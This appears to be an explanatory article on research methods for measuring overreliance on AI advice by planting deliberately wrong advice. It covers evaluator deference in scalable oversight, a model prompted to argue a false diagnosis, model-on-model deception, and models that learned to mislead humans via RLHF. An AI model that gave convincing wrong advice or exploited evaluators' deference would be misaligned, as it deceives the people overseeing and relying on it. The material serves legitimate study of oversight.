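# Measuring Overreliance by Giving Evaluators Deliberately Wrong AI Advice

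## Why the AI must sometimes be wrong

Overreliance on AI means following an AI system's advice when one's own judgment would have been better. To measure it, researchers give evaluators, the people who make the final judgments, a series of items to judge with AI advice on each. The researchers make sure some of the advice is wrong and record which advice the evaluators follow. Advice is anything the AI offers to inform a judgment, such as an answer, a recommendation, an argument, a critique or a fact-check.

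Suppose a rater marks 20 chatbot answers as accurate or inaccurate, with an AI assistant's verdict shown beside each one, and agrees with the assistant on 18. The rater may have read every answer closely and caught the assistant's only two mistakes. Or the rater may have hardly read anything, accepted both mistakes, and arbitrarily rejected two correct verdicts. When the assistant is right, careful checking and blind acceptance usually lead to the same mark, so only the two wrong verdicts reliably distinguish these raters.

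Two items are very little evidence for judging a rater. If an experimenter makes ten of the twenty verdicts wrong, the careful rater will agree with about ten, while the careless rater will still agree with about eighteen.

Separating the trials with right advice from those with wrong advice can change what a study shows. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether explanations help people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Explanations improved overall performance on this measure by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode the AI no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), so the gain did not come from catching the AI's errors.

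### The four combinations

Even agreement with wrong advice is ambiguous, because the rater might have made the same mistake alone. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore have people judge each item twice, once before they see the advice and once after. They argue that it matters ethically whether the AI led someone to abandon a right answer or the person never had one. The first judgment and the advice can each be right or wrong, so every trial falls into one of four combinations, each of which can end well or badly.

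| First judgment | Advice | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Evaluator keeps the right answer (correct self-reliance) | Evaluator switches to the wrong answer (overreliance) |
| Wrong | Right | Evaluator switches to the right answer (correct AI reliance) | Evaluator keeps the wrong answer (underreliance) |
| Right | Right | Evaluator keeps the right answer | Evaluator drops it, against the advice |
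| Wrong | Wrong | Evaluator finds the right answer anyway | Evaluator ends with a wrong answer |

Schemmer and colleagues count only the trials where the evaluator's first judgment differs from the AI's advice. If the two agree from the start and the answer never changes, nobody can tell whether the evaluator relied on the AI or on themselves. If they agree but the evaluator then changes the answer, it is doubtful whether that counts as reliance.

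This rule is sensible, but it leaves out one way wrong advice can do harm. An evaluator who was unsure of a wrong answer might have corrected it if the AI had not confirmed it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. The rule also assumes two possible answers. With more options, the evaluator's first judgment and the AI's advice can be different wrong answers, and an evaluator who switches from the first to the second has followed the AI without becoming less accurate.

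Other researchers define overreliance differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Ten used an older convention, under which anyone who ends up agreeing with wrong advice has over-relied, whatever they thought at first. Another ten used the narrower scheme of Schemmer and colleagues, and the remaining two used a scheme that classifies all eight outcomes as beneficial or detrimental. Two papers that both report "overreliance" may therefore have counted different trials, so it helps to check which ones they counted before comparing their numbers.

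### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

Strictly, overreliance involves a comparison with what the evaluator would have done alone. Many studies do not observe that and instead measure whether evaluators accept wrong advice. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) give the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole despite having the expertise to act differently, and add that overreliance is typically unintentional.

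Underreliance is the opposite failure, in which an evaluator rejects advice they would have done better to follow. An experiment can detect this only if some of the advice is right. If all the advice were wrong, an evaluator who rejected everything on principle would get a perfect score.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the common definition of appropriate reliance as agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. It also notes that the literature has not settled on a definition. Under a stricter definition, reliance is appropriate when people follow advice as often as the information available to them justifies, since they can't be expected to spot an error that information doesn't reveal.

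Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's output is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. It can lead to overreliance, but the two are different. An evaluator might check a wrong answer for ten minutes and still accept it because it seems convincing. To distinguish this evaluator from one who never checked, an experimenter needs a record of the checking, such as the time spent or the sources opened, as well as a count of accepted errors.

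### Trust and reliance

It would be much easier to ask people how far they trust the AI, but trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. *Trust in automation*, a research review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. It places trust in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to action. Other factors, including workload and self-confidence, also affect whether a person who trusts a system relies on it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

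Trusting an adviser is different from accepting a particular piece of advice. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but concludes that the advice is the best option available. Someone else may trust an adviser in general but decide that the advice is mistaken this time.

Questionnaires give some information about reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI also followed its advice more often, but the correlation was .425, which accounts for only about 18% of the variation in how often participants agreed with the advice. Because that measure also counts agreement with correct advice, even a perfect correlation would not show who accepts errors.

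### When people evaluate AI outputs

People grade or compare the outputs of language models, and developers use these judgments to train and test the models. As outputs get longer and more technical, evaluators increasingly need help, often from another AI that criticises an answer or checks its facts. If that AI accepts a false claim and the evaluator does not notice, the mistake ends up in the grade and then in the training data or test score, where nobody has a reason to look for it.

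Researchers in scalable oversight try to design methods that let weaker evaluators, whether people or smaller AI models, reliably supervise stronger systems. In one method, debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. All these methods fail if the evaluator simply defers to the stronger system.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that even highly trained judges may start out believing the model is very competent, since otherwise nobody would be paying them to evaluate it. This is a reason to expect some deference. Deference can also be mistaken for success. In an earlier experiment, people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and argue that a simple rule may explain part of the gain on factual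 questions: answer what you know yourself, and go with the model on the rest. The rule works as long as the model is mostly right, but it doesn't help when the model is wrong about something the evaluator does not know, which is the problem scalable oversight is meant to solve.

### Origins in aviation and psychology

Concern about overreliance is older than modern AI. Lee and See recall an Airbus A320 whose pilots left the autopilot in charge as it crashed the aircraft, and the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned. They also mention paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named these two failures misuse (overreliance on automation) and disuse (neglect of it), terms that much of this literature still uses. They noted that false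 alarms commonly lead to disuse.

Aviation researchers were also early to test people with deliberately faulty aids. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did simplified flight tasks on a computer. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Over 100 events, the experimenters had the aid stay silent on six that called for a response and give a wrong directive on six others. They warned participants that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges were always accurate, so participants could catch every error by checking the gauges. Skitka distinguishes omission errors, where people miss a problem because the aid did not report it, from commission errors, where they follow a wrong directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Both have counterparts in the evaluation of AI outputs, where a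 critique can overlook a real flaw or allege one that is not there.

Participants with the aid handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with about 84 for those without it, but they missed an average of 2.4 of the six silent events, compared with 0.2. Judged by the overall score alone, the aid would have looked like an improvement. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) introduced the comparison between automated and non-automated settings to the journal literature.

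The before-and-after judgment comes from psychology. According to *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, Sniezek and Buckley introduced the "judge-adviser system" to study how people use advice. Usually, a participant estimates a quantity, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise their own. Researchers measure how far the participant moves towards the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested poor advice, and 48% of the way towards those who seemed good. Moving halfway would often be sensible, because the average of two independent estimates tends to be more accurate than either one. People in these experiments therefore generally take too little advice,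 while the aviation researchers worried that operators took too much, so an experimenter should not assume in advance which error will occur.

Later work replaced the human adviser with an AI. In *Advice from artificial intelligence*, Baines, Dalal and colleagues review 120 articles on AI advice and ask which conclusions about human advisers also apply to AI. Experiments today usually combine an aid rigged to give wrong advice, as in the flight simulator, with the psychologists' method of asking for a judgment before and after the advice. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments asked for a judgment before showing the advice.

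### Why researchers plant errors

An experimenter could also let the AI answer as well as it can and wait for natural errors, which it makes while trying to be right. The better the AI, the longer this takes. An assistant that is right 98% of the time makes only about 20 errors in 1,000 items. Schemmer and colleagues had participants sort 16 hotel reviews into genuine and fake with the help of a model that was 86% accurate. A random draw of reviews would have given each participant about two wrong predictions. The researchers also count overreliance only when the participant's first judgment was right, and participants alone were right only about 55% of the time. If that rate held on the reviews the model got wrong, random sampling would have left roughly one usable trial per person. The researchers therefore chose the reviews so that the model was wrong on eight of the 16. Errors selected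 this way count as planted errors, as do errors that the experimenter writes, prompts or assigns. Recchia and colleagues note that one common design, in which the AI is wrong on half the items, gives a study equal statistical power for right and wrong advice.

Natural errors are also unlabeled. The logs of a working system record that a user accepted a suggestion, but rarely whether the suggestion was right. The known errors are largely those somebody caught, so a count based on them leaves out the errors that users accepted without noticing, which are the ones that matter for measuring overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues note that overreliance is harder to detect in advice on life choices, creative work and ethics, where there is no clear benchmark for a correct answer. An experimenter who plants an error in a task with a known answer knows from the start which advice is wrong.

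AI systems also tend to fail on hard items, which people often get wrong too. An evaluator who accepts a natural error may have deferred to the AI, or may have been unable to answer correctly without it. Experimenters can separate these explanations by planting wrong advice on easy items, or by giving one group right advice and another group wrong advice on the same item. In the second design, any difference between the groups beyond chance comes from the advice.

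All this makes the experiment less like ordinary use. Seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed simulated the AI altogether. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review cautions against applying the figures directly to practice. Such an experiment estimates how often people accept advice when it is wrong. Multiplying that rate by the real system's error rate gives an estimate of how many mistakes would get through in use. If evaluators accept 40% of wrong advice and the AI errs on 2% of items, about eight mistakes get through in every thousand items, provided the planted errors are about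 as hard to spot as natural ones.

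## Producing the wrong advice

How closely planted errors resemble natural ones depends largely on how the experimenter obtains them. The wrong advice in the earlier studies listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) includes a simulated adviser's wrong predictions in a maze task, faulty language-model answers to law-school admission questions, and deployed chatbots' own confident mistakes on trivia.

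### Flawed work and flawed advice

When an evaluator reviews work, an experimenter can plant a flaw in the work itself or in the advice about it. Suppose a reviewer has to approve or reject a short function that averages a list of numbers, and an AI critic comments on it. The code may be sound or may crash when the list is empty, and the critique may be true or false.

| Code | True critique | False critique |
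|---|---|---|
| Sound | "This handles an empty list." A reviewer who believes it approves good code. | "This crashes on an empty list." A reviewer who believes it rejects good code. |
| Buggy | "This crashes on an empty list." A reviewer who believes it catches the bug. | "This handles an empty list." A reviewer who believes it lets the bug through. |

Only the false critiques test deference directly, because they are the only ones that mislead a reviewer who follows them. If every function is buggy and every critique is true, the experiment measures how much the critic helps. A reviewer who misses a bug when no critique is shown has not deferred to anyone.

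Studies that plant flaws in the work being evaluated are easy to confuse with studies that plant wrong advice. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. In both studies, the person who planted the flaw also recorded it. Saunders and colleagues explain that they needed this record because raters who see AI critiques report more problems. Without a known flaw, the researchers could not tell whether raters were finding real flaws or accepting misleading complaints about good summaries.

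The critic models in these studies produce some false critiques unprompted. McAleese and colleagues warn that these "hallucinated bugs" could mislead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. But to measure overreliance, an experimenter has to know which critiques are false and record who accepted them.

### Ways to obtain wrong advice

**Writing or editing the advice by hand.** Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, call manual editing the simplest method. In their example, a doctor who wants to know whether medical students rely too much on a chatbot changes a small but important detail in its diagnoses. Laboratory studies often use no real AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) simulated a decision aid for medical emergencies and gave each participant nine correct recommendations and three incorrect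 ones, a mix intended to include enough errors to measure overreliance without making people distrust the system. Errors can also vary in severity. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025), the simulated AI suggested the best target in five trials, a mediocre one in two and the worst in one.

Writing the wrong advice by hand gives the experimenter full control, but it takes a lot of work, and the mistakes people invent may not resemble the ones AI systems make. McAleese and colleagues concede that the bugs their contractors wrote are distributed quite differently from natural ones.

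One way to produce wrong advice is to tell a model to mislead. Hunter and colleagues gave GPT-4o Mini a question about a woman with breathlessness and a widely split second heart sound. The model typically gives the right answer, an atrial septal defect. They then added a system prompt, a hidden instruction that shapes the model's replies, asking for a false answer with a short and convincing explanation. The model diagnosed aortic stenosis instead. The same prompt works on many other questions, so this method takes much less work than editing answers by hand.

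Researchers can also prompt a model to give wrong advice in a live conversation. For *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) built a GPT-4o chat window into a survey of seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Hidden prompts made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting one, with a short rationale in both cases. However, a model may follow such instructions badly, for example by giving a weak argument or one that contradicts its conclusion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also specified which type of error the model should put into a plan, and aimed for errors that an AI might make by misreading the task or reasoning incompletely. But different tasks got different types of error, and the authors acknowledge that this may have affected how participants behaved.

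**Assigning a side to argue.** In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer. Typically, half of the assigned answers are wrong. The adviser gets the same instructions for right and wrong answers, so the two kinds of advice should be similar in length and confidence, though they may differ in quality. Recchia and colleagues point out that a model may argue ineffectively for a wrong answer, particularly if its training rewarded truthful ones. In open consultancy, the adviser picks its own answer, which removes this problem, but the experimenter no longer controls which items get wrong advice.

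An experimenter can produce wrong advice by choosing questions that the model gets wrong even when it is meant to answer correctly. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because online text rarely mentions them. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

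Such a question set does not last. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest question but were often right on the others. A single model can also change its answer between conversations. Recchia and colleagues selected questions by asking the model each one directly. They then had every participant discuss four questions with the live model, three that it had got right and one that it had got wrong. They later read the 72 conversations in which a participant ended up right although the model's original answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, the model had supported the correct answer during the conversation, so these participants had not resisted wrong advice.

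An experimenter can record the wrong answers in advance, whichever method produced them, and check each one before participants see it. Marcoccia and colleagues began with a live model, which failed to respond to about 10% of requests. In their later experiments, participants saw one of three recorded wrong answers to each question, chosen at random.

The drawback of recorded advice is that participants can't question it. In 40 of the 72 conversations that Recchia and colleagues read, participants had reached the right answer by eliciting contradictions from the model, combining what they learned from different questions, or both. Recorded advice could therefore make people look more gullible than they would be in a real conversation.

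### How detectable an error should be

Hunter and colleagues advise planting mistakes that are not too obvious but matter enough to reveal overreliance. If a chatbot says Paris is in Italy, nearly everyone will reject the answer, and the study will find very little overreliance even if the same people would accept a subtler error.

Errors that nobody could detect cause the opposite problem, because accepting them is mostly a sign of ignorance. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used 30 questions with two possible answers each, which people first answered alone. Average accuracy was 47%, ranging from 19% on the hardest question to 88% on the easiest. With only two options, anyone who gets a question wrong has already chosen the answer that wrong advice would recommend, so 81% of people would agree with wrong advice on the hardest question before seeing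 it, compared with 12% on the easiest. If 85% agreed with it afterwards on both questions, the advice would have raised agreement by 4 percentage points on the hardest and 73 on the easiest.

The distinction also applies when the evaluator is an AI model. *An Assessment of Model-On-Model Deception* (2024) had models judge answers first without an explanation and then with one that argued for the false verdict. It counts a model as deceived only if its first judgment was right, and classes a model that was wrong both times as "naive" about the subject.

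People's ability to detect an error also depends on what they can look up. Participants in Skitka's flight simulator could catch every error by reading the gauges, even if they knew little about flying. A good planted error is probably one that evaluators would miss at a glance but could find with reasonable effort and the sources they have. One way to test this is to tell a pilot group that every piece of advice contains a mistake and ask them to find it. An item is too hard if the group can't find its mistake.

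How serious the error should be depends on the task. Hunter and colleagues recommend planting a small error when a small error would ruin the result. When speed matters as well as accuracy, quick advice with a minor error may still be worth following, so the planted error has to be bad enough to outweigh the time saved. They suggest planting errors of varying severity if that threshold is unknown.

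McAleese and colleagues made their bugs subtler by giving the contractors an AI critic and asking them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They did not enforce this rule strictly, but it still made the bugs noticeably harder to find. Taken too far, this procedure would select errors that no evaluator could catch.

### Separating bad advice from hard questions

A model's natural errors tend to fall on hard items, so the rate at which people accept them can be a misleading measure of overreliance. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77.0% of the time when the model was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. Participants who rejected a wrong suggestion answered correctly only 28.9% of the time, so most of those who accepted one might well have been wrong anyway. The adoption rates alone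 would look like a serious failure to tell good advice from bad.

Experimenters can introduce the same problem by trying to make the wrong advice realistic. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* placed its three wrong recommendations on borderline cases so that the system's mistakes would look believable. But those cases may also be harder for people, so a participant who accepted a wrong recommendation might have made the same choice without it.

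AI and people often find different tasks hard. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) used an image classifier that was right 85% of the time, and warned participants that it might do well on difficult images yet miss some that looked easy. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether errors on easy tasks affect reliance differently from errors on hard ones. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five, either the simplest or the most complex, and then bid to use the tool. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not significant. The bids measured willingness to use a tool after seeing it fail, so they don't show that people catch errors equally well on easy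 and hard items.

The basic safeguard is to measure unaided accuracy on every item, with people like those in the main study. The experimenter can then pair each wrong-advice item with a right-advice item of similar difficulty. Rotating right and wrong advice over the same items is better still. With 20 items, half the participants might get wrong advice on the odd-numbered items and the other half on the even-numbered ones. Each participant then sees ten errors, and the experimenter can compare responses to the same item under right and wrong advice.

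Shaw and Nave randomised right and wrong AI answers across the same seven puzzles. A separate group solved the puzzles without AI and got 45.8% right, so more than half of its answers were wrong even without wrong advice.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) generates errors at random. For each item, the program draws a confidence level between 50% and 95%, displays it, and makes the advice right with that probability. In a second version, the true probability is lower than the displayed one, which makes the assistant overconfident without concentrating its errors on hard items. The disadvantage is that the number of errors varies between participants. The well-calibrated version would be wrong on 5.5 of 20 items on average, but most participants would see three to eight errors.

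Some studies need an AI that is wrong in a consistent pattern, so they can't rotate which cases it gets wrong within an experiment. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* changed the pattern between experiments instead. Its simulated diagnostic aid was wrong on samples with a 40/60 ratio of dark to light in one experiment and on 60/40 samples in the next, so a result that appears in both is unlikely to come from a quirk of one kind of sample.

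Questions chosen because the model fails them are awkward to rotate between correct and wrong advice. The experimenter has to write the correct advice or prompt for it, and it may then differ from the wrong advice in style as well as correctness.

### Wording and reasons

Participants may learn to recognize wrong advice by its style. If wrong answers are shorter or more emphatic than right ones, people can reject them without judging the content. The simplest precaution is to have one model write both kinds of advice under the same limits on length and format.

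Experimenters can also test whether superficial features give away the wrong advice. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of real and fabricated citations, includes a classifier trained only on title length, number of authors and year. It beat always guessing the more common label by 4.6 percentage points, just under the paper's 5-point threshold for evidence of a usable shortcut. A similar test for advice would measure how well word count, hedging and formatting predict whether a piece of advice is wrong.

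The reasons given in the wrong advice need checking as well as the verdict. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations make people rely more on a model's answers, including incorrect ones, and that inconsistencies within an explanation can reduce overreliance. A model told to give a wrong total might add the numbers correctly and then give a different total. Participants who reject that advice have noticed a contradiction, which is easier than finding an error in a coherent argument.

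The heart example from Hunter and colleagues has a milder version of this problem. The model's explanation is that aortic stenosis makes the heart work harder and so changes the timing of the heart sounds. This is broadly true but doesn't support the diagnosis, because it doesn't explain the wide splitting in the question. A student who checks each statement separately might find nothing wrong. Before using such an item, an experimenter should decide which claim is false and whether a careful reader could discover it, and have a subject expert confirm both.

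### Planted against natural errors

No published study appears to have given people both planted and natural wrong advice on the same items and compared how often they accept each. The closest comparison is of flaws in the work being evaluated, rather than in the advice. McAleese and colleagues compared bugs inserted by their contractors with bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself, and found the inserted ones harder to catch and more severe on average. However, an earlier rater had spotted all of the natural bugs, so the comparison probably makes natural errors look easier to catch than they are.

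*Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI reviewers on contradictions planted in scientific papers and on real mistakes, and every system did worse on the real ones. The paper suggests that its planted contradictions may sometimes read unnaturally, which would make them easier to notice. The method of planting errors also affects how easily they are detected. In *HALLMARK*, GPT-5.1 scored 0.85 at detecting fake citations made by altering real ones, but only 0.66 on those that a language model had invented.

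Some planted errors pass for genuine ones. *CORRECT* (2025) inserted errors into the logs of AI agents working in teams and asked expert labellers to pick out the real failures. The labellers judged 47.1% of the planted cases and only 42.3% of the genuine ones to be genuine, little different from guessing. But a set of errors can pass such a test without being representative. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) had a model write 196 faulty programs in the style of students. Annotators attributed 164 of them to humans and rated the model's errors as more plausible than real students' errors. Yet the model had mostly produced clean, textbook mistakes, while the students' mistakes were messier and more varied.

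There is also some evidence that deliberate and unintended misleading differ inside the model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, on a model that had learned to mislead people as a side effect of training on human feedback. The probe did little better than chance. In earlier work, probes had detected faulty programs from a deliberately corrupted model with a score of 99.3%, where 50% is guessing. People don't see a model's internal activity, so this doesn't show that they would find one kind of error harder to catch, but it is a reason not to assume that a model told to lie behaves like one that is sincerely mistaken.

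An experimenter could fairly easily test whether people accept a model's genuine mistakes more often than wrong answers it was instructed to defend. Models often give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, so the experimenter could collect genuine right and wrong answers to the same questions, then instruct the same model to argue for the same wrong answers. Different participants would see each version, at matched length. If people accepted the genuine mistakes more often, experiments that rely on instructed errors would be understating overreliance, and the size of the gap would roughly show by how much.

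## Setting up the session

### The share of wrong advice

Once the advice is ready, the experimenter must decide how much of it should be wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave made about half of the AI's answers wrong. With 20 items, an even split gives ten trials of each kind, so the study can estimate people's response to right and wrong advice equally well. If only a quarter of the advice is wrong, each person has just five trials for estimating how often people accept errors. If the trials are independent, the standard error of that estimate (the typical amount by which chance throws it off) is about 41% larger than with ten. The standard error of the estimated gap between acceptance of right and wrong advice grows by only about 15%, because there are now 15 trials with right advice.

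If half the advice is wrong, people may notice and stop listening. On a question with two options, an adviser that is right half the time is no better than guessing. In *Adjust for Trust*, doctors diagnosed patients with an AI that was wrong about 29% of the time, and rated their trust in it after each case. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, but only 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The study measured trust but didn't assign it, so some of the difference may arise because some doctors were more trusting to begin with. Still, frequent errors probably lower trust, and a study that includes them would then understate how often people accept errors from an AI they consider reliable.

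Many experimenters compromise by making a quarter to a third of the advice wrong. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants with a fictitious AI that was wrong in one case out of three. They note that this is close to the accuracy of real systems that predict reoffending, such as RisCanvi in Catalonia, so frequent errors are realistic in that setting. Even a quarter is far too many for a chatbot that is right 98% of the time, but at the true error rate, most participants would see no errors in 20 items.

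Marcoccia and colleagues gave participants only wrong AI advice on their film questions, so those who deferred to the AI could not have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But this design does not measure underreliance, and the researchers acknowledge that people might behave differently with an AI that is usually right.

It is less clear how much the error rate matters within this range. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), people diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue image contained more dark or light cells. A simulated AI was always wrong about images with a 40/60 ratio of dark to light cells. In one experiment, 10 of its 60 recommendations were wrong, and participants with the AI misclassified 35% of the images it got wrong. In the next, 10 of 40 were wrong, and participants who started with the AI misclassified 37%.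 In the earlier experiment, 58% of participants with the AI noticed errors, compared with about 81% of all participants in the later one. So a higher error rate went with more people noticing the errors, but not with fewer people following them. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Early and late errors

Sessions with the same number of errors can differ in when the errors occur. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* tested an image classifier of constant accuracy whose errors came either at the beginning or at the end. Early errors gave domain experts a bad first impression that continued to lower their trust. Novices over-relied on the classifier because they didn't know enough to detect its errors.

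A larger study found much weaker effects. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, showed participants blurred photographs in which a fictitious classifier had drawn a box around a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The classifier was right on 60% of the 40 images for every group. Its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for a third. The order had a small but significant effect on how closely participants agreed with the classifier, but no effect on how accurate and trustworthy they rated it. In a second experiment, the researchers concentrated the errors in one of two sessions and led participants to believe that the classifier had been updated in between. The order then had no significant effect on agreement.

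Participants in this task could judge each box by looking at the picture. First impressions may matter more when people can't easily check the advice and have to rely on the adviser's record.

Experimenters often begin with correct advice so that participants don't distrust the AI early on. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, made the first two recommendations correct for this reason, and Vicente and Matute kept errors out of the first ten trials. This precaution is reasonable, but the resulting acceptance rate applies to an AI whose early advice was correct. The rate would probably be lower if the early advice were wrong.

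Acceptance can also drift during the session. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, people using the AI made more mistakes on the last five wrong recommendations than on the first five. The researchers suggest fatigue, habit or growing trust as possible reasons. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) found no such trend, which was expected because participants got no feedback.

After any opening run of right advice, the experimenter should randomise the order of the trials and record each trial's position. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, the only wrong recommendation always came third and last, so any effect of the error was mixed up with the effects of practice and tiredness. In their second experiment, they used three wrong recommendations and randomised the order, except that the first recommendation was always right.

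### What to tell evaluators

Agudo and colleagues did not tell participants how accurate the AI was, because officials who use such systems usually don't know. They describe an earlier experiment in which Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues told participants that a program for predicting reoffending was right 68% of the time. Participants changed their prediction in only a minority of cases after seeing the program's estimate, perhaps partly because they had been told its accuracy.

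Telling participants how accurate the assistant is creates a problem when the experimenter has added errors. Suppose the real assistant is right 98% of the time, but the added errors lower that to 75% in the session. Participants who hear "98%" and believe it have a good reason to accept the advice, so the experiment partly measures the effect of a false statement. Telling them "75%" is honest, but it describes a worse assistant than the one the experimenter wants to study. A neutral statement that the assistant can make mistakes is true of both versions. Every group should hear the same statement, unless the experiment is testing warnings as a remedy.

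Researchers also choose whether to reveal the correct answer after each question. In *Adjust for Trust*, a participant might be asked whether it takes three or four units of information in DNA to encode one amino acid. The participant chooses an answer, sees that the AI recommends "three" with 85% confidence, and gives a final answer. The program then reveals that "three" is correct, and the participant rates their trust in the AI before the next question. Over 30 questions, people can learn how good the AI is and adjust how much they rely on it.

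In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers also gave participants feedback after each trial. Participants identified objects in distorted photographs with help from one of three AI classifiers: one less accurate than people, one about as accurate, and one more accurate. People did better with any of the three than alone, and the researchers found no sign of automation bias. They suggest that feedback helped participants learn when to trust the AI. They add that people are good at recognising everyday objects, and that rating their confidence may have made participants think harder. The experiment did not vary these factors separately, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

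Feedback does not always solve the problem. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave participants feedback and paid them for each correct answer, but wrong AI answers still made them less accurate. People who grade chatbot answers for a living also rarely find out whether their grades were right, so an experiment about that work should probably leave feedback out.

Paying participants for accuracy gives them a reason to check the advice, but the effect is hard to predict. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid 10 cents for a correct answer and deducted 10 cents for a wrong one, participants asked for the AI's advice less often and gave more correct answers. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found a nonsignificant tendency in the other direction, with people deferring more to wrong advice when more was at stake. People who badly want to be right may check the AI more carefully, or they may rely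 on it more because they doubt themselves.

The payment rule also determines when guessing is worthwhile. If a correct answer earns 10 cents, a wrong one costs 10 cents and "I don't know" pays nothing, participants can expect to gain by answering whenever they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. Without the penalty, a guess can earn money but not lose it, so few people who care about the money would say "I don't know".

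### When to ask for the judgment

In a sequential design, evaluators judge an item without advice, then see the advice and give a final judgment. In a concurrent design, they judge once, with the advice in view. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential design and four used a concurrent one, with some using both. The sequential design has become standard largely because measures such as relative self-reliance depend on whether the evaluator was right before seeing the advice.

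The concurrent design is closer to much real work, where the AI's verdict is already on the screen. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues chose it because doctors, for example, may incorporate an AI's recommendation while forming their own opinion.

Asking for a judgment first might also change how people respond to the advice. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people who read witness testimony about three crimes. The advice-first group saw the AI's assessment of the defendant's guilt, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The judgment-first group gave their own judgment before seeing the AI's assessment and confirming or changing it. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of the judgment-first group gave an accurate judgment of their own, compared with 36.8% of the advice-first group.

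This difference mainly shows the harm done by the advice, not a benefit of asking first, because the judgment-first group had not yet seen the wrong assessment when it gave that judgment. Committing to a judgment did not protect people much. Once people in this group had seen the assessment and could confirm or change their judgment, only 43.2% were accurate, compared with 34.2% of the advice-first group, and the difference was not significant.

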